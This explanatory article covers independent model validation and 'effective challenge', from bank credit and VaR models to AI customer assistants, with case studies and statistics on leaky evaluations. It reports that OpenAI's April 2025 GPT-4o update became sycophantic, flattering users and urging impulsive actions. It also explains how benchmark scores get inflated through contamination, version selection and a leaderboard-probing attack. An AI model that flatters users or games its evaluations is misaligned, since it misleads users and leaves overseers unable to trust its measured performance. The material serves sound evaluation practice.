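# Independent evaluation of AI models: effective challenge in model validation

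## What model validation is and how it differs from development

In model validation, people who did not build a model assess whether it performs as expected and suits its intended use. The practice developed in banking, where staff rely on models to grant loans, value securities and calculate how much capital the bank must hold. US supervisors published the best-known account of it in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted that text for the banks it oversees as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The supervisors replaced the guidance in April 2026, but validators still use most of its vocabulary, including "effective challenge", its term for the standard that validation must meet. Effective challenge means critical analysis by objective, competent people who can get a model changed.

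### Models and model risk

The FDIC defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has input, processing and reporting components, and the reporting component turns the estimates into information a business can use. Validation covers all three components, so a misleading report counts as a fault even when the calculation is right.

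Take a lender that uses two models. One is a scorecard that estimates the probability that a borrower will default. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, built a small synthetic scorecard of this kind, and its arithmetic is short enough to follow. The input is utilisation, the share of available credit that the borrower has drawn. The scorecard sorts borrowers into three bins, with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.8, and gives each bin a "weight of evidence":

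$$\text{WoE} = \ln\frac{P(\text{bin} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{bin} \mid \text{bad})}$$

The weight is positive if the bin is more common among borrowers who repaid than among those who defaulted. The probability of default is then $PD = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $z = -2.0 - 0.8\,\text{WoE}$. Another formula converts this probability to a score. A score of 600 means odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower repays, and every 20 points doubles the odds. The lender approves borrowers who score 550 or above, which means a default probability of roughly 10% or less. A borrower in the top bin, with a weight of −0.4, has a default probability of 15.7% and a score of 536, so the lender declines the application.

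The lender's other model is an assistant that answers customers' questions. A vendor trained the underlying language model, and the lender added a search over its policy documents, a set of standing instructions, connections to its account systems and a rule for passing difficult cases to staff.

Whether the assistant counts as a model depends on the supervisor. The 2011 definition requires quantitative output, which text is not, though the FDIC also asks for rigorous control of more qualitative approaches. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) accepts qualitative output. In Canada, the financial supervisor, OSFI, will apply *Guideline E-23* from May 2027, and its definition of a model names AI and machine learning. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or images. It leaves banks to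 choose suitable controls through their own risk management, so an American lender has to decide for itself how to validate the assistant.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. Ahmadi Achachlouei deliberately introduced an error into one version of the scorecard by giving the top bin a weight of +0.7 instead of −0.4. A borrower with utilisation of 0.9 then scored 561 instead of 536, which changed the decision from a decline to an approval. A model without errors can still be misused. If the lender built its scorecard on salaried borrowers and then applied it to small firms, its lending decisions could be bad even if every calculation were correct. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* that general-purpose language models are especially open to misuse because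 staff can easily put them to uses that nobody approved.

### Development, verification, monitoring and audit

Developers run many of the tests a validator would, such as checking accuracy, trying extreme inputs and looking for situations where the model performs badly. Validation differs in who judges the results. The FDIC wants validators who are not responsible for building or using the model and have no stake in the verdict. It considers the developer an important source of information, but never a sufficient one. It also accepts that developers and users may be best placed to do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party critically reviews that work and adds its own tests.

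Software verification checks only whether the code does what its specification requires. The PRA expects banks to test any quantitative method for correct implementation. For models, it also expects them to check whether the model is applicable to the decision it supports and whether its assumptions hold in that business. In another of Ahmadi Achachlouei's planted faults, the deployed code put a utilisation of exactly 0.8 in the middle bin instead of the top one, which understated the default probability by 4.6 percentage points and raised the score by 11.5. The score was still below 550, so a test that compared only decisions would have missed the fault, but a test of the numbers at the boundary exposed it. If utilisation stopped predicting default, the lender would lose money, and no such test would reveal the problem because the code would still match its specification.

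Monitoring means checking a model after release. The FDIC counts it as part of validation, whereas OSFI lists it as a separate stage in a model's life cycle. The difference is smaller in practice because OSFI also lets reviewers assess the monitoring results.

Internal auditors check whether validation happens, on time and with enough rigour, but do not repeat the validators' tests. *Auditing Model Risk Management*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors, groups these roles into "three lines of defence". The first line consists of business heads and the owners, developers and users of models. The second includes validators, along with the rest of risk management and compliance. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board. Developers pass a new model to its business users, who try it out. It then goes to the validators, who send it back to development if it fails. Bhattacharyya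 and colleagues, at the bank Wells Fargo, keep this division for generative AI. In their scheme, developers choose the underlying language model and build an evaluation framework for it, while validators review that work, run independent tests and check that the model behaves in production as it did in development.

The IIA dropped the word "defence" from "three lines of defence" in 2020. *The Three Lines Model*, which explains the change, describes the lines as roles that one team may combine. First-line and second-line roles both belong to management, so a validator may ultimately report to the same executives who want the model in use. Only internal audit is independent of management. Because small firms may not be able to separate even these roles, the IIA accepts that their developers or users may run the validation tests, with a party such as internal audit reviewing the results. The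 FDIC says that auditors who do validation work should take no part in assessing the bank's model risk framework as a whole.

### The three elements of validation

The 2011 guidance divides validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To assess whether a model's design is conceptually sound, validators read the developers' documentation and evidence, ask whether the theory, data and variables suit the purpose, and do more testing where the evidence is thin. In sensitivity analysis, for instance, they change an input slightly and see whether the output moves by a plausible amount. On the synthetic scorecard, increasing utilisation from 0.79 to 0.80 raises the default probability from 11.1% to 15.7%. A validator might accept that jump to keep the scorecard simple, but the lender ought to know about it.

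The assistant is harder to examine in this way. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of the data behind a large language model. Validators can review the lender's own choices, including the model it picked, the instructions it gave the model, and the settings that control how randomly the model selects words. They can also ask whether a simpler tool would do, such as one that extracts passages from a document instead of summarizing it. The FDIC took a similar position on purchased models long before chatbots. Under its approach, a bank validates its own use of the product and, where it cannot see the code, relies more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models.

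Ongoing monitoring includes "process verification", which checks that inputs remain accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. It also includes "benchmarking", which to a bank validator means comparing a model's inputs and outputs with those of another model or data source, such as a credit bureau. AI researchers use "benchmark" to mean a fixed, usually public set of test questions with a scoring rule. Monitoring should also track overrides, cases where staff reject the model's output. If overrides are frequent or regularly improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

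Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Its main form is back-testing, in which validators compare forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use, over a span that matches the forecast horizon. The FDIC does not accept a holdout (data set aside during development) as a substitute. One reason is that a holdout from the same years as the training data comes from the same economy, so it cannot show how the scorecard performs in a different one. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's test set, one developer's note called the calibration (the match between predicted and observed default rates) acceptable, yet one segment of borrowers had 45 defaults against 20 expected. The automated checks missed this until Ahmadi Achachlouei added a calibration test for each segment.

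Validators can check a credit model's predictions against the defaults observed a year later. An AI assistant's answers have no comparable outcome, so validators have to grade the answers themselves, for example by checking whether the retrieved documents support them. Because human grading is expensive, Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect automated scorers to do much of it, while people grade a sample to measure how often the scorers are wrong.

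### The parts of an evaluation pipeline

A test result depends on much more than the model. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of model $m$ on a benchmark as a chain of functions:

$$S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $P$ the prompt that presents each question, $I$ the procedure for running the model, $E$ the extraction and scoring of answers, and $A$ the rule for combining the scores into one number. In validation, someone also has to set a threshold for an acceptable score, and the result has to be reported to the people who will act on it. At each of these points, the evaluator may be using something that belongs to the developer.

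| Part of the pipeline | Scorecard | Customer assistant | What evaluator and developer may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Past borrowers and whether they defaulted | Customer questions with acceptable answers | The sample, or the method of cleaning and labelling it |
| Running code | Script that feeds borrowers to the scorecard | Program that sends questions with instructions and settings | Code libraries, prompts, configuration files |
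| Scorer | Comparison of predicted and observed defaults | A person or an AI model that marks answers | The definition of default, or a marker from the same model family |
| Thresholds | Largest acceptable gap | Share of answers that must be right | A pass mark that the developers proposed |
| Report | Accuracy by type of borrower | Kinds of failure, with examples | The developers' own account of the limitations |

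Some sharing is unavoidable, since both sides need the same model and the same statement of its purpose. The danger is a common-mode error, a mistake that appears on both sides of a comparison, so the comparison can't detect it. An early version of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test software reused the reference code in the deployed scorecard, so it compared the code with itself. That version passed all 15 of its own checks. The current version has two separate implementations, but the same author wrote both from one specification, and the paper acknowledges that they may still share mistakes.

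Faults in the evaluation pipeline can greatly change a model's score. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. One benchmark stopped the model's output at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning, before it had answered. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) records a spread of 56 points for one model across different prompt templates and scoring methods, while methods compatible with the model agreed to within two points. These are extreme cases. In the audit, the choice of answer-extraction program changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. Serious faults can also go unnoticed. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of evaluation software, describes data that passes between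 components in the correct format but is then processed with the wrong formula, which produces a false score and no error message.

### Why a benchmark score is not validation

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that a vendor's high score on a public finance benchmark would not give the lender grounds for releasing its assistant. The benchmark tested the language model, but customers will use a whole application that splits and indexes documents, retrieves passages, assembles prompts and decides when to call a person. A fault in any of these steps can produce a wrong answer even if the model is excellent. The public questions also do not cover this lender's products, internal policies or local terminology. Even specialised tests such as FinanceBench, which poses questions about company filings, reduce financial work to fixed items with reference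 answers, while real customers ask ambiguous questions and omit details.

They also object that a score can miss two kinds of problem. Once the assistant can use tools, it may give an answer that looks correct after looking something up without authorisation or failing to refer the case to staff, and only a record of the intermediate steps would show this. The vendor may also replace the model with a newer one that scores higher but refuses different requests or uses tools less reliably, so the lender has to test again.

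Payzun and colleagues base their argument on their experience of validating such systems at financial institutions and report no experiment. Berriche and colleagues did measure how narrow benchmarks can be, though in another field, cybersecurity. In four of the eight benchmarks they audited, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge and hardly any tested analysis.

A public credit dataset is also a poor test of a lender's scorecard, because it describes some other lender's borrowers and a common way to score such models measures how well they rank borrowers from safe to risky. If a scorecard halved every default probability, the ranking and the score would stay the same, but the lender would expect only half the losses it was going to suffer. For this reason, the FDIC warns that tests of ranking and tests of absolute accuracy serve different purposes.

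Payzun and colleagues want evidence on the application's data, design, performance, governance and technical implementation rather than a single score. Together, this evidence should support approval, conditional approval or rejection. They use benchmarks only to compare models and for initial screening. Lenders should be careful even with these uses, because when Berriche and colleagues ran their benchmarks under one standard set of rules, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

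## What effective challenge means

To improve a model, validators have to find its faults and get someone to fix them. According to the FDIC's text of the 2011 guidance, this requires incentives to look for faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to bring about a change. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other US banking agencies replaced these conditions with expertise, sufficient independence and organisational standing. The new list is similar but differs on what motivates a validator.

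### The 2011 and 2026 definitions

| | 2011 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenges the model | Objective, informed parties | Objective experts |
| Motive | Incentives, which grow stronger with separation from development, suitable pay and a supportive culture | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Skill | Technical knowledge and modelling skills | Expertise to make a critical and objective challenge |
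| Power | Influence, which comes from explicit authority, stature and senior managers' support | Organisational standing and influence |
| Timing | Not part of the definition | The whole life of the model, from development to monitoring |

Independence removes an incentive to approve a model, but it doesn't give a validator an incentive to search hard for faults. Suppose the lender from the previous section hires an independent validator, who has never met the scorecard's developers and earns the same salary whatever she concludes. She gains nothing by spending three weeks on the data instead of three days, and any objection will make her unpopular with colleagues who want to use the scorecard. The FDIC tried to provide the missing incentive through pay and performance reviews that reward critical work, and through a culture that encourages staff to question decisions. The Federal Reserve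 mentions incentives mainly as a possible source of conflict between the groups that develop and validate models.

The word "sufficient" leaves each bank to decide how much independence it needs. The Federal Reserve judges validation by the rigour of the review, regardless of how the bank is organised. This differs less from the 2011 text than it seems, because the FDIC had already written that independence was "not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. Neither text therefore settles whether validators need a separate reporting line.

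The 2026 definition also extends challenge to model development. A validator who questions the scorecard's data before anyone fits a model to it can prevent months of wasted work, but she may later have to assess a design she helped shape.

### Evidence for each condition

Motives are hard to observe, so the FDIC looks at how complete and clear validators' documentation is, what problems they identify, and what managers do about those problems. A validation report that only repeats the developers' claims suggests a weak motive, even if its author works in a separate department.

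Competence means knowing both the technique and the business. A statistician might check every formula in the scorecard and still miss that the lender counts a rescheduled loan as repaid, which an experienced loan officer would notice. Qualifications are indirect evidence of such skill. A more direct test would be to plant faults in a copy of the model, as Ahmadi Achachlouei did with the synthetic scorecard, and count how many the validators find. That study also showed that skill matters separately from independence, because its automated checks missed the badly calibrated segment until someone thought to look for one.

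The FDIC accepts formal signs of influence, such as title, rank and reporting lines. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings, and they should report to someone with enough stature to get a timely response. The best evidence of influence is a record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one.

A record of the changes validators have brought about can be hard to interpret. If it shows no changes in three years, the models may be excellent or the validators may have no power. A long list of changes could consist of corrected typing errors. A more useful log would give each objection, the developers' reply and the result, including cases where the validators lost. An outsider could then see whether the validators ever won an argument that cost the business money.

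### Challenge from a model's users

A model's users also have good reasons to want it to work, and they see it in operation every day. The FDIC values their questions, particularly when they make developers explain and justify their assumptions, but it considers users poor substitutes for validators.

Challenge from model users may be weak because the model barely affects their results, because they expect a correction to hurt their business, or because they consider change expensive and difficult. It also tends to cover only part of the model, since users concentrate on whatever affects their own performance figures or pay. It tends to be one-sided as well, because few people complain about an error that benefits them.

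The planted error that got a risky borrower approved shows how this might work. The borrower gets the loan and the sales team meets its target, so neither has a reason to object. If the error had instead got a safe borrower rejected, both might have complained within days. Over time, such complaints would push the lender to correct errors that make the scorecard too strict but not those that make it too lenient. The FDIC adds that users may conclude a model carries little risk simply because decisions based on it have turned out well so far.

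The 2026 text has none of these warnings. The Federal Reserve describes users' input as a source of business context and practical insight, and expects managers to raise questions particularly when a model's outcomes are unexpected. But an unexpectedly good result may prompt fewer questions than an unexpectedly bad one. The cases below suggest that the older warning is still needed.

### The London Whale

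JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades whose risk a newly approved model had understated. Supervisors had issued the 2011 guidance, which described effective challenge, almost ten months before the bank began using the model.

The loss arose in the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of the money was in high-quality bonds, but the CIO also held a smaller portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against a borrower's default. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) reports that in December 2011 the bank's leaders told the CIO to shrink this portfolio while keeping trading costs low and preserving the chance to profit from corporate bankruptcies. Bruno Iksil, the trader whom the press later called the London Whale, proposed buying more protection against defaults by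 risky companies and paying part of the cost by selling protection on safer ones, and the portfolio grew.

A limit on value at risk (VaR) should have restrained the CIO. VaR is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, at a chosen level of confidence. If the one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one day in 20. In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its own VaR limit on four consecutive days, and it also exceeded the higher limit for the whole bank. According to the Senate's investigation, senior managers approved a temporary increase while they waited for a new model, which the CIO expected to cut its VaR by 44%.

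The new model's builder reported to a trader who had asked for it and thought the old model overstated the risk. A separate team, the Model Review Group, reviewed the new model. JPMorgan's internal task force later examined the approval, and *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013) quotes the relevant pages of its report. On 23 January the trader told the modeller to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The CIO's market risk staff, whose job was to control the traders' risk, regularly asked the reviewers about the approval's progress. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up under this pressure and may have become more willing to overlook flaws that were already apparent.

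One flaw was that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand. The task force reported that the reviewers had noticed this and considered it prone to error. They approved the model anyway, on condition that the CIO automate the process, and nobody checked whether it did. The reviewers also required little back-testing and relied heavily on test results that the CIO had submitted.

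The model went into use on 30 January, and the CIO's reported VaR fell by about half. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives the first-quarter figure as $67 million under the new method and $129 million under the old one. Outsiders had little chance of noticing, because JPMorgan did not disclose the change when it announced its preliminary results in April, and the new figure was close to the $60 million that either method gave for the same quarter of 2011. Meanwhile, the portfolio's net notional size, roughly the gap between protection bought and sold, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

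The task force found several errors in the new model. The best known concerned hazard rates, which measure how likely a borrower is to default in a given period. To calculate a relative change in the rate, the modeller meant to divide the difference between the new and old values by their average. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

$$\text{intended} = \frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}}{(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{old}})/2} \qquad\qquad \text{calculated} = \frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{old}}}$$

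The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula gave a change of 9.5% and the spreadsheet gave 4.8%. Halving every change also halves the measured volatility, on which VaR depends.

The task force did not blame the whole fall in reported VaR on this one formula, even though the fall was also about half. According to the extracts in *How JPMorgan lost over $4B*, it could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument, and changes in correlation would have offset part of the error's effect. Another fault also lowered reported VaR. Some contracts traded so rarely that the model received the same price for several days in a row, which made them look less volatile than they were.

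JPMorgan had at least one clear warning. On 10 April a spreadsheet error left a $400 million loss out of that day's VaR. Staff at the investment bank, a different division from the CIO, noticed it first. The CIO corrected the figure promptly, but nobody looked further because they took it for an isolated mistake. JPMorgan later found the other errors and went back to the old model.

Incentives were bad throughout. The modeller reported to a trader who wanted a lower number, and the employee who ran the model each day reported to the modeller. As the FDIC would expect of model users, the traders objected to the model that made their risk look high and accepted the one that made it look low. Influence failed as well. The Model Review Group had seen a serious weakness and had the authority to refuse approval, but it approved the model on a promise to fix it. Some of the CIO's risk managers told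 the task force that they did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and its chief risk officer was new to the role while the traders were building their positions.

Because these failures happened together, the case cannot show that any one condition was necessary. It also cannot show that a correct VaR figure would have prevented the loss, since the figure would have helped only if someone in charge had been willing to act on it. The bank had already raised the limit once, and Zeissler and colleagues note that the traders and their managers disregarded several other measures of risk in the same quarter. The one limit they did respect was on an estimate of how the portfolio's value would change if credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from risky borrowers, all widened by a tenth. The portfolio breached that limit on 22 March, and Ina Drew, the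 head of the CIO, stopped the trading the next day.

### The GPT-4o release

The people who raised concerns about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o seem to have had both the skill and the motive to do so. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described what went wrong in a post-mortem, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

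Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's. It also asked experienced staff to talk to the model and judge its behaviour. The automated results looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to decide on releases did not include one for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers. It gave the numbers more weight and completed the release on 25 April. Within two days it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap and began to restore the previous version on 28 April. It later said that releasing the new version had been the wrong decision.

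The testers lacked influence because nobody had decided beforehand how much their judgement should count. The case is better evidence for this condition than the London Whale, where much else was wrong, but it does not isolate the effect of influence. The testers had mostly worried about tone and style, and their hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. A manager who hears that a model feels slightly off has little to act on, and a company that stopped every release on such grounds might release very few models. Influence depends partly on competence, because a precise finding is harder to dismiss. If the testers had measured the rate of sycophantic answers, they might have won the argument without any change in their rank.

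User approval misled OpenAI in both training and testing. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. Because people often like agreement, the same bias could enter the model during training and improve its test results. This is a common-mode error, and it is one-sided in the way the FDIC described in bank staff, because users who enjoy being told that they are right seldom report it as a fault.

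OpenAI responded by promising to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. This gave the testers more of what the 2011 definition calls influence. But a promise is weaker evidence than a record of keeping it, so the test is whether OpenAI has since held back a model that its users liked.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

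Staff who expect to suffer for objecting have little incentive to object, however skilled they are. A dispute at OpenAI concerned whether staff had suffered for objecting. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute over AI Risks*.

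OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

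The public accounts do not establish who is right. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for work that outside evaluation depends on, and their colleagues now have a reason to keep quiet. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing confidentiality, which any company must be able to do, including against its safety staff. Even then, the case could weaken effective challenge, because the remaining staff will act on what they believe happened. An organisation can reduce this risk by writing down in advance what its researchers may tell an outside evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases.

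The case is weaker evidence on whether protection from dismissal is necessary. People sometimes object even when it does them serious harm. But a validation system has to work with ordinary employees over many years, so it can't depend on finding someone willing to lose their job over each bad model.

### Whether the three conditions are enough

Suppose the lender appoints an ideal validator for its customer assistant. She understands language models and lending, her bonus depends on the quality of her reviews, and the chief executive will withdraw any product she rejects. If she bases her verdict on test results the developers send her, she still meets all three conditions set in 2011 and all three set in 2026.

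She can still approve a bad assistant. Say that the assistant is not good enough, but has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. The developers test it on ten separate samples of questions and put only the best result in the folder. If the ten results are independent of each other, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

So a bad assistant now has a 65% chance of reaching her with a passing result. Nothing in the folder is false, and the developers may sincerely believe that the failed runs had faulty questions. Her skill helps only if it leads her to ask how many runs there were, and even then she depends on the developers for the answer.

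Inside one organisation, a powerful validator can often get the missing runs by demanding them, so her influence includes access to evidence. That influence is not enough when the evidence belongs to another organisation. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may keep their code, data and methods from the banks that buy their models. The lender's validator can stop the lender from using the assistant, but she can't make the vendor show her how it trained the underlying model. She has to run her own tests on the finished product, and she needs data and software to do that.

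The FDIC recognized this gap, but its remedy, having independent reviewers add their own tests, is not part of the definition of effective challenge. A bank that considered only its validators' incentives, competence and influence could overlook it.

The London Whale shows how much a simple independent test can reveal. Assume that daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, and that a model halves the true volatility. Its 95% VaR should lie 1.645 standard deviations below the average, but it will lie only 0.82 below. Losses will then exceed VaR on about 21% of days instead of 5%. In a quarter with 60 trading days, the bank would see about 12 breaches instead of the three it expected. A validator could discover this without opening the spreadsheet. She could also have run the old and new models on the same positions and asked why one gave half the risk of the other. The FDIC expects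 such a gap to trigger an investigation, though it warns that the error may be in the benchmark.

Even this back-test needs accurate data on gains and losses, and at JPMorgan the traders supplied the data. Zeissler and colleagues recount that from January the traders hid part of their losses. Many firms value their holdings at the midpoint between the price at which dealers will buy a contract and the higher price at which they will sell it, but the traders used whichever end of the range suited them. The CIO's own valuation control staff and the bank's controller both reviewed these valuations, and neither objected. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. Even a capable person running a back-test against the traders' figures would have seen understated losses, and so probably fewer breaches.

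Some doubts about the valuations came from outside the bank. Several of JPMorgan's counterparties, the firms on the other side of Iksil's contracts, disputed how much collateral the two sides owed each other. They had no authority over JPMorgan's models and no duty to validate them, but they did not depend on JPMorgan's traders for prices.

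## Why evaluation data must be kept from developers

Developers can spoil test data without altering it, just by using it while they build the model. A test score estimates future performance only if nobody used knowledge of the test to train or choose the model. Developers use whatever results they see, because their job is to improve the model. Test data therefore loses value once developers can look at it, or can submit a model and get back a score.

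The premise about scores is a matter of statistics. If a model has no connection with the particular $n$ items in a test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score $S$ lies more than $\varepsilon$ from its true accuracy $A$:

$$P(|S - A| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 1,000 test items, the chance that a model's score differs from its true accuracy by more than five percentage points is at most 1.3%. This bound doesn't apply to a model that has memorised the answers, which scores 100% whatever its true accuracy. For this reason, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

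Developers who see the evaluation data can fit the system to it even when they act in good faith. Suppose a lender's developers run 1,000 evaluation questions through its customer assistant, see that it gets overdraft fees wrong, and add an instruction about them. The instruction may well help customers, but because the developers wrote it to fit those 1,000 questions, the score will probably rise more on those questions than on the ones customers ask next.

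How much value evaluation data loses depends on how knowledge of the test gets into the model. Test items can leak into the training data, or developers can use test scores to pick the best of many versions or to keep revising a model.

### Leakage into training

In a scorecard, leakage can occur when one borrower has two loans, one in the training data and one in the test data. It also happens when developers choose variables using the whole dataset before splitting it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which the statistician David Freedman picked variables that seemed related to an outcome and then ran a regression on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships although none existed.

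In language models, leakage is usually called contamination. Developers train these models on much of the public internet, so a published test question may end up in the training text by accident. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, gives this as a reason for using live questions. Visitors to its site type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes to scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

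In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a developer could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. They trained three versions of one language model with the same settings and amount of training, changing only the share of the data that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users, where an AI judge compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

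| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set with no human votes, so the result is not evidence about the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to a claim about the leaderboard, but most tests that a validator would use are also fixed sets. A more serious problem is that the win rates do not show why the model improved. It may have become better at the kinds of questions Arena users ask, which would be real progress if the lender's customers asked similar questions, or it may have learned particular questions.

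Live questions also leak, because people ask the same ones again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-copies. A developer that runs its model on its own servers also receives every question the model is asked during testing. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants of a model instead of one, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A lender that tests its assistant through a vendor's servers likewise sends the vendor its test questions, which matters when the lender decides who should hold sealed data.

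### Selection among many versions

Suppose the developers build 100 versions of the assistant, each of which would answer 80% of customers' questions correctly, and test them all on the same 1,000 questions. Assume for now that the versions make their mistakes independently. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126,$$

or 1.26 percentage points. The developers keep the version with the highest score. On average, the largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so they can expect the winner to score about

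$$80 + 2.51 \times 1.26 \approx 83.2\%.$$

The winning version's true accuracy is still 80%, so its expected score on 1,000 fresh questions is 80%. Nobody cheated, and no question entered the training data. Yet a validator who saw only the winning score would be badly misled, because a single version with a true accuracy of 80% would score that high less than 1% of the time.

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from 1.9 points for 10 versions to 3.2 for 100 and 4.1 for 1,000. The size of the test matters more. With 100 versions, the excess falls from about 6 points on a test of 250 questions to about 1 point on a test of 10,000. When developers try only a few versions on a very large test, selection alone produces little excess.

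Correlated errors shrink the effect. If the scores of any two versions have correlation $\rho$, they share part of their luck, and picking the best gains nothing from the shared part. The expected excess becomes

$$2.51 \times 1.26 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

points, which is 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.0 at 0.9. High correlations are common in practice. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, looked at the top 50 entries in a competition to predict the quality of photographs and found that their scores rose and fell together across different samples of the test data, apparently because the entries failed on roughly the same photographs. Correlation makes the comparison between versions fairer, but it does not make the level of the scores more reliable. If the 1,000 questions happen to be easy, all 100 versions will score too high together.

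Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner's score is usually due partly to merit. If the true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the sampling error, the best score will be about 84.5%, and the version that achieved it will have a true accuracy of about 82.2%. Choosing by test score gains the lender a little over two points of real accuracy, but the winning score overstates the version's accuracy by about the same amount. Developers should therefore keep selecting versions using their own data, and someone should then test the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it.

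Selecting settings by their scores on tuning data can leave developers with a model that does worse on new data than one they had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines this problem, called overtuning, in settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. About 60% of the tuning runs showed no overtuning. Where it occurred, it was much milder if developers averaged results over repeated splits of the data instead of relying on a single holdout.

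### Repeated feedback

Developers can learn far more from a test if they use each score to shape the next version of their model. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this by attacking a competition leaderboard without using any knowledge of the subject. Contestants submit guesses for a hidden list of yes-or-no labels and receive a score. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by taking a majority vote on each label. Each kept list is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds these slight advantages together.

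With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random lists, the combined list would score about 57%, while the best single list would score about 52%. On labels outside the leaderboard, the combined list is right half the time because it is built from random guesses. The bias from this attack grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of labels, while the bias from choosing the best list grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. A hundred times as many submissions would make the attack's bias about ten times as large, as long as $k$ stays well below $n$.

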